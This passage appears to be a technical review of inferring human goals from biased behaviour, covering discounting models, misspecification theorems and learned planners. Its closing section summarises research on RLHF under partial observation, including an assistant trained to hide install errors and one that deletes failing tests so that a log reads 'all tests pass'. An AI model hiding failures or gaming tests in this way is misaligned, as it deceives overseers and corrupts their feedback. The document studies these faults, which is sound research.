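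Temptation explains these paths only if the café's value falls within a certain range relative to the doughnut's. With a doughnut worth 4, Alice's path requires the café to be worth between 7 and 12. Below 7 she would have gone straight to D1, and above 12 she would have walked past D2. Beth's path requires a value between 9 and 12. If k were 2, the range for Beth would be 9.7 to 20, and if k were ½, no value would work. Evans and colleagues likewise report that Beth's path is most probable when the café's utility and the strength of discounting are in balance.

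### The priors

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by five components:

- the utility of each restaurant, which in their version can include a second amount one step after the meal, so that food can be tempting and then disappointing;
- the agent's initial beliefs, for example about which restaurants are open;
- the agent's type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting;
- the discount rate k;
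- the amount of noise in the agent's choices.

Each component has an independent uniform prior over a limited range. The program divides the continuous quantities into a grid of values, calculates the probability of the observed path under each combination of values, and applies Bayes' rule.

The uniform priors are less neutral than they look because they assume independence, which implies, for example, that people who love doughnuts are no more impatient than anyone else.

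### Three explanations of one path

Now suppose the observer doesn't know whether the two doughnut shops are equally good or whether Alice knows that D1 is open. Apart from random error, her path has three explanations: she prefers the doughnuts at D2 (taste), she wanted the café but gave in (temptation), or she wanted a doughnut and didn't know that D1, the closer shop, was open (ignorance).

To calculate how the posterior divides among the three explanations, we give each a prior probability of one third and each utility a uniform prior from 0 to 10. We also assume that Alice makes no random errors, takes the shorter of two equally good walks, and discounts, with k = 1, only under the temptation explanation.

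| Explanation | What the utilities must satisfy | Share of possible utilities | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | D2's doughnuts, already better than D1's, also beat the café | 67% | 52% |
| Ignorance | A doughnut beats the café | 50% | 39% |
| Temptation | The café is worth 1.75 to 3 times as much as a doughnut | 12% | 9% |

Temptation gets a low probability because it explains the path only if two numbers closely match, and most pairs of numbers don't. For its probability to reach about 50%, the observer would have to consider it ten times as likely as each of the other explanations before seeing the path. Evans and colleagues' full model also assigns a higher probability to false beliefs and preferences than to temptation, for the same reason.

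Observing Alice on two more walks would distinguish between the explanations. On one, someone tells Alice beforehand that D1 is open. On the other, she starts from a place where D2 and the café are equally far away in opposite directions.

| Explanation | Original walk | After learning that D1 is open | D2 and the café in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | D2 | D2 | D2 |
| Ignorance | D2 | D1 | D2 |
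| Temptation | D2 | D2 | Café |

Beth's path is ambiguous too, because the noodle shop lies on the longer route. If the shop is closed, she may have taken that route to avoid temptation, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and walked on to the café. The second explanation combines a belief with a preference, as in the umbrella example. If Beth was fairly sure that the shop was open, she must have valued noodles highly to go there, but if she thought it was closed, we can't infer from her path how much she likes noodles. It would help to watch her on a day when she knows the shop is closed, since she would then take the longer route only to avoid temptation.

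### What random error alone would suggest

In another example from Evans and colleagues, the same agent takes three walks with different street layouts. The agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's long route. The model still gives a probability of 59%, plus or minus 5 points, that the agent prefers the café. This probability rises as the prior makes high noise less likely.

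Without time inconsistency, the model infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and must treat the café visit as an error. If we simplify each walk to a single noisy choice, the best fit is a 67% chance of doughnuts, whatever the layout. The temptation explanation predicts doughnuts when the agent has to pass the shop, and the café when it can easily avoid the shop.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller and two co-authors, gives a similar example about procrastination. An agent has a deadline and decides each day whether to work or wait. Doing the work lowers the agent's utility by 1, and each day of waiting reduces the eventual reward by 0.1. The observer knows these figures but not the reward, the noise or the discount rate.

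A naive agent with k = 2 and a reward of 4 puts the work off until the last possible day. On the first day, working is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. Waiting continues to look better until the last day, when working is worth 0.07 and not working is worth 0, so the agent does the work.

The textbook compares two observers who watch an agent delay in this way. One assumes that the agent plans well apart from random error. The other also allows for naive discounting. Shortly before the deadline, the first observer concludes that the agent doesn't care about the task, and gives a 0.5% probability that it will do the work at the last minute. The second gives about 20%. This is still low because the agent may not care, or may be too impatient to work even on the last day.

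When the agent does the work, the first observer has to conclude that the agent cares a great deal about the task and is extremely erratic, because it missed a good opportunity day after day. The second observer also raises the estimated reward but hardly changes the estimated noise. Both observers can explain the final action, but the first would expect erratic behaviour on the next task as well.

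### The comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people explain such paths in the same way. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's or Beth's path. They knew the agent was well informed, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice's path, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's. The alternatives included wanting variety, liking doughnuts and liking a long walk. But the information participants received had already ruled out ignorance and made a taste for doughnuts unlikely.

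The second experiment removed this information. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Few answers were classed as "other". The three highest-scoring categories were the same for people and the model on both paths, but this is a weak test because only "other" was left. It is more informative that people readily suggested false beliefs, such as one about a closed noodle shop, without prompting.

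In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, in which the agent ate doughnuts twice and visited the café once. Fifty-four per cent inferred that the agent preferred the café, compared with the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and report a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, 7 points is the standard error, and the interval should be about twice as wide. The result is good evidence that people don't just assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one, but it doesn't establish that they infer the opposite.

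As with the food trucks, the walker was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a better standard than human judgement.

### How a short list blocks trivial solutions

The list of biases excludes most of the degenerate solutions from earlier sections, and makes one of them unlikely.

An agent who wants nothing remains possible but, as with Anna's trips to the park, this explanation fits badly because random choices would rarely produce Alice's path. An agent who wants exactly what it did is impossible because utility comes from restaurants, not from individual turns, so Alice can't have a special liking for walking towards the café and then turning left. A perverse agent is impossible because noise can't be negative. The observer also can't attribute a new false belief to Alice at every corner, because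 she starts with one set of beliefs and updates it by Bayes' rule.

The remaining explanations have few adjustable numbers, and the same numbers must account for every choice. The textbook's example of short-sighted planning illustrates this. Suppose someone can choose each day between chocolate and an unfamiliar option, which has a 30% chance of being champagne and is otherwise nothing. Whichever it is, it stays the same every day. Champagne is worth 20, and the observer wants to infer chocolate's value.

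A person who plans well should be more willing to experiment when many days remain, because they can enjoy a lucky discovery for longer. Declining to experiment is sensible only if chocolate is worth at least 9.2 with two days to go, or at least 16.2 with ten. A person who thinks only about today declines whenever chocolate is worth more than 6, however many days remain.

If Anna declines with ten days to go, she may love chocolate or she may be short-sighted. The textbook finds that estimates based on these two assumptions move further apart as the number of days grows. A second observation can rule one out. If she later turns down champagne itself for chocolate, she loves chocolate. If she accepts a guaranteed prize worth 12 instead of chocolate, chocolate is worth less than 16.2 to her, so she must have been short-sighted. If we could assume a separate bias for each choice, we could explain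 any combination of choices and would learn nothing from them.

### When rewards are unrestricted

The results so far have depended as much on the limits on what agents can want as on the list of biases. Skalse and Abate remove those limits, so any state and action may have its own reward. They also add a third type of agent, the resolute agent, who makes a plan at the start and follows it even after her preferences have changed.

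In the main example, an agent can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

Before she buys the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. The naive agent buys it but then goes home. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would go home, so she never buys it.

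Now suppose that Anna is naive, and that the observer knows this and also knows her discount rate. A very different set of rewards explains her choices equally well:

| | Buying | Exercising | Enjoying the benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Anna likes buying memberships | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both explanations, at the start buying is worth 1 more to Anna than going home, and at the gym exercising is worth 1 less than going home. The probabilities of her choices are therefore the same under both, even if her choices are noisy. But a helper who ignored discounting would encourage her to exercise under the first explanation and leave her alone under the second.

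Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated agents with noisy choices, behaviour determines the reward only up to a version of potential shaping adapted to the type of agent. The observer can still freely choose one number for each state, as with exponential discounters. The new rewards have no simple formula, but the observer can calculate them by working backwards from the end of the episode.

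They also show that an observer generally cannot use the inferred reward to work out what the agent would do with a different kind of discounting, which matters to anyone who wants to help a hyperbolic discounter act more consistently. In nearly every such environment where actions affect which states the agent reaches, every reward function has a rival that produces the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting, unless the two kinds of discounting shrink a reward by the same proportion over the first step. This holds for all three types of agent, even with unlimited data. The theorem guarantees only that a rival exists, and whether an observer would find it plausible depends on the prior.

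With unrestricted rewards, the observer can't identify the bias either. Suppose the best action in each state has a reward of zero and every other action has a negative reward the size of its shortfall from the best. The future is then always worth zero to an agent who expects to choose well, so her patience makes no difference. In Anna's case, buying at the start has a reward of 0 and going home has −1, while at the gym, exercising has −1 and going home has 0. These rewards fit her behaviour whether she is naive, sophisticated or perfectly consistent, just as the log-policy reward fits at every discount factor.

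A modest restriction can rule all of this out. If the observer knows that buying is worth −1 to Anna because of the price, and that going home is worth 0 in both places, only the first explanation in the table remains. No exponential discounter fits, because someone who expects to go home from the gym has no reason to pay for it. The observer can therefore infer both her bias and her wish to be fit. But the inference is sensitive to the assumed values. If buying is really worth −0.9, the observer will overestimate the value of the benefits by 1.2.

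An observer who has identified all the rewards must still decide which of Anna's conflicting preferences count. She wants to exercise before she buys the membership, but not once she is at the gym. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted utility as the agent's real preference, so on their account Alice prefers the café even though she chose the doughnut at the door. This is a normative assumption, though one many people would accept. Skalse and Abate note that when an agent's preferences change, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

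### Biases that are not on the list

Skalse and Abate leave open which type of agent best describes people, and how much harm assuming the wrong discount function does. They also suggest adding other biases, such as biases about risk. But adding biases one at a time won't produce a complete list. *What are biases anyway* points out that the word "bias" covers objects of very different mathematical types, so no single template generates them all. For example, hyperbolic discounting changes how Anna weighs delays, while forgetting changes what she believes. Each added bias also gives the observer another way to explain the same choices.

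An observer who considers only the biases on Evans and colleagues' list can mistake an unlisted bias for a listed one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and still misses it because he underestimated how long the paper would take. Such an observer could easily take him for a procrastinator.

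## Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so some researchers have tried to do without one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, whatever the biases involved, and then used it to infer what the demonstrator wanted. They illustrate the risk of a fixed list with an overoptimistic graduate student. An observer who mistook him for a procrastinator might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

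### What many tasks can rule out

Shah and colleagues' planner D takes a description w of the environment and a reward function r, and returns the policy D(w, r). If D could be any function, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply and no amount of data would help. Shah and colleagues therefore make two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Suppose an observer watches Anna look for a different item in each of a hundred shopping centres, all with different layouts. In a single centre, her behaviour would fit a planner that returns the route she took, whatever her goal. To cover all hundred, that planner would have to store a hundred routes, and a planner that works out routes from layouts and goals would be far simpler. Looking up a stored route for each layout still counts as planning in the same way,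 so the assumption alone doesn't exclude it. Shah and colleagues therefore also need the planner to be simple, which they encourage by penalising large weights in the network.

No number of tasks rules out reward reversal, because the observer can reverse the planner and all hundred rewards together. The shared planner helps a little, because it leaves only two combinations of signs, with every task reversed or none. If each centre had its own planner, the observer could reverse any selection of the hundred tasks, giving 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

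A greedy planner can also fit Anna's behaviour in every centre if the reward for each spot already includes the value of everything she can reach from there. She then only has to step towards the neighbouring spot with the highest reward.

The second assumption rules out both of these solutions, and Shah and colleagues offer two versions of it. In the first, the demonstrator is close to optimal. This excludes the reversed planner, which is as bad as the original is good, and the greedy planner, which does badly under most rewards. In the second, the observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. If someone has sent Anna to buy milk and she walks to the supermarket, she isn't trying to avoid milk. One such task determines the sign of the reward in all the others, although the observer needs many more to learn the details of how she plans.

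Each version leads to a different error when its assumption is wrong. If Anna plans badly, an observer who assumes she is near-optimal will tend to conclude that she wanted the results of her mistakes. If she went for milk but also stopped to look at shoes, an observer who thinks the goal is known will wrongly learn that she takes poor routes, and will carry this error into every reward inferred afterwards. Shah and colleagues also concede that their first assumption is strong, since people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of task.

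### A planner built as a neural network

Value iteration is a standard way to compute a plan. It starts with a value of zero for every state. In each round, it calculates the value of every action from the rewards and the current values of the states the action may lead to, then gives each state the value of its best action. After the first round, only states with a reward of their own have a value other than zero. Each later round spreads those values one step further.

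On a grid, a move leads only to nearby squares, so its value is a weighted sum over those squares, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. Image-recognition networks use the same operation, called a convolution, and also have a standard operation for taking a maximum. A value iteration network repeats these two operations several times and learns the weights from data. Different weights correspond to different ways of planning. For example, a planner that expects to slip often would spread its weights more widely over the neighbouring squares.

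Gradient descent can maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions under such a network by changing either the weights or the rewards. If the rewards are fixed, it changes the weights until the predicted policies match the observed ones, so the network learns how the demonstrator plans. If the weights are fixed, it changes the rewards to infer what the demonstrator wants.

Shah and colleagues' first algorithm uses known rewards:

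1. Train the weights on 7,000 tasks whose rewards are known.
2. Fix the weights and infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.

The second has no known rewards and relies on near-optimality:

1. Simulate an optimal agent in 7,000 random tasks and train the network to imitate it.
2. Use this planner to infer provisional rewards for 8,000 tasks performed by the real demonstrator.
3. Adjust the weights and the rewards together.

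The third step does not penalise the network for moving away from optimal planning. The only push towards optimality comes from the starting point, because gradient descent makes small improvements and tends to settle on a good solution near where it began. The reversed solution fits equally well, but the network would have to pass through planners that fit badly to reach it. The starting point therefore acts as a prior, though nobody can state its strength as odds.

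### How well the learned planners did

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids with walls, where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, and five had biases: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would succeed. They also tested a noisy version of each, for twelve demonstrators in all.

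The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational agent, then kept it fixed. They also tried an exact version of value iteration that assumes near-optimal choice. The table gives average scores for the six noise-free demonstrators, the six noisy ones and all twelve.

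| Planner used to infer the reward | Noise-free | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near optimal and learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The two networks that learned did better on average than the two with a fixed assumption. But when the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the two learning algorithms earned 86.9% and 86.2%. In the paper's appendix, 86.2% is the result for a variant of the second algorithm that alternates between weights and rewards, and the algorithm as described earned 88.5%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" the gain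 from learning the bias.

That is right for the noise-free demonstrators. The exact planner was the wrong model for five of the six and still scored 96%, against 87% for the networks that learned. The results for the noisy demonstrators don't support it, because there the exact planner's noise assumption was also wrong, and its score fell to 48%. An exact planner with the right amount of noise would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't report one. On average, learning from known rewards gained about 10 points over the better fixed assumption, and approximation lowered the score by about 11 points with an optimal demonstrator, so the two effects were of similar size.

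The most instructive result came from removing the near-optimal start. Without it, the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, or −3.9% in the alternating variant. Yet the network became better at prediction. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner, whose rewards earned 98%, predicted only 26%. (Accuracy is low partly because many squares have several equally good moves.)

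The score was 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards no longer depended on the demonstrator and that the weights accounted for nearly all the behaviour. Fully reversed rewards would probably have scored far below zero, because they send the agent to the worst squares. Anyone choosing between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have picked the one with the worthless rewards.

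### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

*Human irrationality* avoids the approximation problem by using exact calculations in small environments, so any error comes from the model of the demonstrator. It starts from the update used in value iteration, called the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R + γV(s′)]

Changing one part at a time gives a family of biases, each with a number that sets its strength:

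| Part | Replacement | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | An average that favours better actions | Noisy choice |
| T | Tⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| T | T × exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| R | log(1 + R) for gains, −c log(1 + \|R\|) for losses | Distorted gains and losses |
| R + γV | The larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV | Attention to the best moment only |
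| γ | A smaller γ, or a limited number of updates | Short-sightedness |

A further version covers hyperbolic discounting.

A perfectly rational demonstrator can be harder to learn from than a noisy one, because a rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards. Suppose Anna values cake at 1, 2 or 3 more than an apple. If she is perfectly rational, she takes cake every day in all three cases. If she is noisily rational with τ = 1, she takes it on 73%, 88% or 95% of days, and an observer who watches enough lunches can tell which case is true. This works only if the observer knows that τ is 1, since otherwise the size of the reward is undetermined again.

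The paper proves that this gap can be as large as possible. In some environments, a rational agent's policy gives no information about the reward, while a noisily rational agent's full policy identifies it exactly, however many candidate rewards there are.

Short-sightedness has a similar effect in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. The driver cares about speed to one of four degrees, which the observer initially thinks equally likely. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way in every case, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters enough. Watching this driver raises the probability the observer assigns to the true degree from 25% to a geometric mean of about 50%.

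The effect also appeared in random environments with ten states and 64 possible rewards. For every bias except distorted gains and losses, biased behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour at one or more strengths of the bias. That comparison uses the best strength for each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. The observer also knew the exact bias, which nobody does with real people. The paper suggests training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This might avoid the problem of not knowing their bias, but the paper doesn't test it on people.

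### When a wrong model is worse than none

In the same environments, an observer who treated biased demonstrators as noisily rational often ended up with worse beliefs about the reward than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior.

Suppose Anna passes a bakery worth 1 to her and could walk on to a second, which an observer thinks is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3 to her. It is worth 3, but Anna considers only the next street, so she always stops at the first bakery. An observer who knows she plans this way learns nothing about the second bakery from her choice, and still gives each value a probability of 50%.

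An observer who assumes noisy rationality with τ = 1 and no discounting expects her to stop at the first bakery 73% of the time if the second is worth 0, but only 12% of the time if it is worth 3. After seeing her stop at the first bakery once, this observer gives the true value, 3, a probability of 14%. After seeing it five times, the probability is about 1 in 8,700. More data makes the error worse because the observer treats each repetition of the same bias as new evidence that the second bakery is worth 0.

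The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many of the paper's simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These results give some support to using a short list of biases, provided the list contains something close to the true one.

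These results look much worse for the rationality assumption than Shah and colleagues' scores, partly because the two papers measure different things. *Human irrationality* measures the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function. Shah and colleagues measure how well a plan based on the inferred reward performs in the environment where the demonstrator acted. An observer who is badly wrong about most of the grid can still score well there by identifying the best square, but would do worse if that square became unreachable.

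### How far small errors spread

The simulations cover only a few biases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study more generally which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes a model f, but the demonstrator follows another model g. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R), where R is the true reward. The model f is robust to this error if R′ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. Under one, both reward functions must have the same optimal policies, and under the other, they must rank all policies in the same order.

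| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best actions remain the most frequent | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The result for noisy rationality holds because any policy that gives every action some chance is noisily rational for some set of action values, and the most frequent action has the highest value in that set. If Anna takes the best option most often, the observer will identify it correctly, even if her mistakes follow no known formula. If she usually gives in to temptation, the observer will mistake the tempting option for the best one.

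None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial environments. The discount factor matters because of potential shaping. An observer who assumes γ = 0.95 can add a potential to Anna's reward without changing the predicted behaviour. If her real discount factor is 0.9, the shaping terms no longer cancel. A potential of 100 at the bakery leaves an extra reward of (0.95 − 0.9) × 100 = 5 for going there, and a larger potential leaves more.

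A prior can limit this damage. If the observer has good reason to think rewards are small, a potential of 100 becomes implausible. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent who is rewarded for only one transition. A wrong discount factor does no harm in that case because it doesn't affect which policy is best. More generally, the result is right at least 95% of the time if the true reward has a 95% probability of belonging to some restricted set, the model is robust within that set, and the algorithm picks from the set whenever it can.

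In those theorems, two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so a negligible error counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this with a distance between 0 and 1. They remove differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, including potential shaping and scale, then compare what is left. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Even by this less strict measure, a very mild misspecification can produce a very large error.

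Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first prove an equally bad result. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half its largest possible value. In their proof, a driver has a slight extra tendency to choose exactly the angles that the observer happened to record. These tiny spikes in probability hardly change the driver's overall behaviour, but they make the recorded angles the most likely ones under the true reward. The observer's model has no spikes, so the observer attributes the same angles to a very different reward.

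Hong and colleagues think such a driver is unlikely to exist, and prove a second result for smoother behaviour:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. If c is positive, improving the model of the demonstrator reduces the largest error the observer can expect. Hong and colleagues report that in grid environments and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model also led to small errors in the inferred reward, both with simulated biases and with demonstrations by real people.

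The condition on c is hard to meet. If two reward functions predict the same behaviour, the log-probability is flat between them, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. So the theorem helps only if another assumption has already removed every ambiguity. Hong and colleagues acknowledge assuming a unique reward function for simplicity. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring errors by the plain distance between rewards, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for cake are very close but lead to opposite behaviour.

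The two sides don't contradict each other, because Skalse and Abate describe what can happen under any reward function, while Hong and colleagues describe what usually happens under additional conditions. For Skalse and Abate, the practical question in choosing a model of human behaviour is how much misspecification a researcher or a learning algorithm has to remove before the inferred rewards become accurate. No one has measured that for real people, because it would require knowing what they want.

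### Learning the reward directly

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, as an image classifier predicts a label from a photograph. Shah and colleagues' first algorithm instead learns how rewards lead to behaviour, and then has to search for a reward that would explain the behaviour observed.

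Each training task consists of recorded behaviours and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network summarises the behaviours, and another combines this summary with a state to predict the reward there. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. The labelled states can include ones the demonstrator never visited, so the network can learn about states the demonstrator avoided.

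Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, if there are enough tasks and the network is flexible and trained well enough, its prediction approaches the average reward under the posterior. Planning with this average gives the best expected result, as Ramachandran and Amir showed for the Bayesian method. The observer does not need to write down a likelihood or a prior, because the network learns their combined effect from the labelled examples.

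On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the method scored close to the maximum for all twelve kinds of demonstrator, and matched or beat their first algorithm on each. For this test, the network received whole policies instead of recorded paths. Much of the loss in the 2019 experiment therefore seems to have come from learning an approximate planner and then working backwards through it, rather than from learning from data.

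Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with demonstrators that behaved far more strangely than any on the list of biases. Some reached towards the mirror image of the goal, and others circled the mirrored position without touching it. When the task was to pick up an object and place it somewhere, some only gestured towards the destination. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures covered 82% of the distance to the goal, averaged over the whole attempt, compared with 90% when trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

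These results required 12.8 million labels in the main experiments, where the network trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, it still managed half the distance in a simple reaching task when the demonstrators circled the mirrored goal, but only 2% in the pick-and-place task. When the labels didn't cover every state the robot might reach, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places and the robot exploited them.

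All the labels came from the simulator. The robot tasks came with reward functions, which the researchers used with small changes. They also designed the demonstrations, so they knew what each demonstrator was supposed to want. The known rewards in Shah and colleagues' first algorithm came from a simulation too.

Relying on the labels also assumes that behaviour and rewards are related in the same way when the network is used as they were in training. A network trained only on demonstrators who reach for the mirror image of their goal would presumably misplace the goal of someone who reaches straight for it. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover that case.

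This assumption applies to the prior as well as the planner. Suppose a network trains on the lunches of 1,000 people, with labels showing that 990 of them value the dish they choose at 1, while the other ten choose badly and value it at −1. When Anna takes cake, the network will predict a reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the labels had been split evenly, it would predict zero from the same choice. The 99 to 1 odds that Anna chooses well, which were originally an observer's opinion, now come from counting labels. If Anna isn't typical of the people in the training data, an observer can't tell this from her choices.

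With real people, somebody has to supply the labels. A researcher can assign a goal, as Reddy and colleagues did in Lunar Lander, but people may plan differently when they pursue a goal of their own. Schwarzer and colleagues list ratings, stated preferences and facial expressions as possible sources, and call using them an important open problem. But Anna's smile at the cake can serve as a label only if the observer already assumes that she smiles at things she likes.

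## Preference feedback from evaluators whose beliefs are unknown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its performance depends on how developers curate those choices. But people choose based on what they believe an answer contains or a program did, and they can be wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the training rewarded the wrong movement.

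### A log with no error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only part of what an assistant did. In one example, the evaluator, whom we will call Anna, sees only a log. The assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a toolkit called CUDA. The driver adds 1 to the value of the outcome for Anna, and a working toolkit adds another 10. A failed attempt at the toolkit subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides the error message.

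If the log includes the driver but not the toolkit, the assistant may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or it may have failed on the toolkit and hidden the error, for a total of −5. Suppose Anna thinks these are equally likely. Her expected total for this log is then −2. A log that shows the failure has a total of −4, so she prefers the one that leaves out the toolkit.

Now suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Installing the toolkit openly is worth 3.5 on average. Installing it with errors hidden is worth 3, but looks to Anna to be worth 4.5. The standard method treats her choices as judgements of what actually happened, so it trains the assistant to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Training favours the open installation only if Anna is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

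Suspicion can also do harm. If the attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after the driver. But if Anna is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping seems to her to be worth −4.4, less than the −2.5 that an open attempt is worth. The assistant therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it has nothing to hide. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any worse policy that the standard method prefers to the best one must have at least one of these two faults.

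Neither fault would arise if Anna knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because her errors would then cancel out on average. But training changes how often the assistant hides its mistakes, so she would have to keep her beliefs up to date, which real people often fail to do. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people who had limited time or competence to check answers and programs.

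### What known beliefs leave undetermined

Suppose the developers know Anna's beliefs exactly. Let G(s) be the total reward of a sequence of events s, and B(s | o) the probability she gives to that sequence when she observes o. Lang and colleagues assume that she chooses noisily between observations according to their expected value:

Ḡ(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

With unlimited comparisons and a known temperature, the log-odds of her choices give every difference between two values of Ḡ, and nothing else. Let G′ be some change to the total rewards. If we write B as a table with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence, the change has no effect on any Ḡ exactly when

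BG′ = 0

The changes G′ for which BG′ = 0 form the kernel of B. The change must also come from rewards for individual states that add up over time. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity, and prove that a total reward function fits the feedback if and only if it equals the true one plus a member of this set and a constant. When Anna sees everything, each observation corresponds to one sequence, so only G′ = 0 meets both conditions.

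A minimal example from the same work has three actions, a, b and c, where a and c look the same. Suppose Anna asks an assistant to repair a program that fails its tests. The assistant can delete the failing tests (a), admit that it can't find the fault (b), or repair the program (c). After either a or c, Anna reads that all tests pass, and she thinks deletion and repair are equally likely. The numbers are invented, and τ = 1.

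| Reward function | Delete tests | Admit defeat | Repair fault | Expected value of "all tests pass" | Anna prefers "all tests pass" to an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 73% |
| Alternative | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 73% |

The alternative ranks the worst action highest, and no amount of feedback can rule it out. In general, if Anna gives deletion a probability q, we can raise its reward by any amount t and lower the reward for a repair by tq/(1 − q) without changing her choices. Deletion ranks highest once t exceeds both R(b) − R(a) and (1 − q)(R(c) − R(a)), which are 4 and 5 here. This is possible even if Anna is almost certain that the assistant repaired the fault.

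A prior can favour one of these reward functions over the others, but not always a good one. Suppose the developers give each reward the same Gaussian prior centred on zero. If Anna prefers the report to an admission, the most probable reward function rewards deletion and repair in proportion to how likely she thought each was. It therefore ranks deletion highest if she thought deletion was more likely than repair.

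### When the ambiguity disappears

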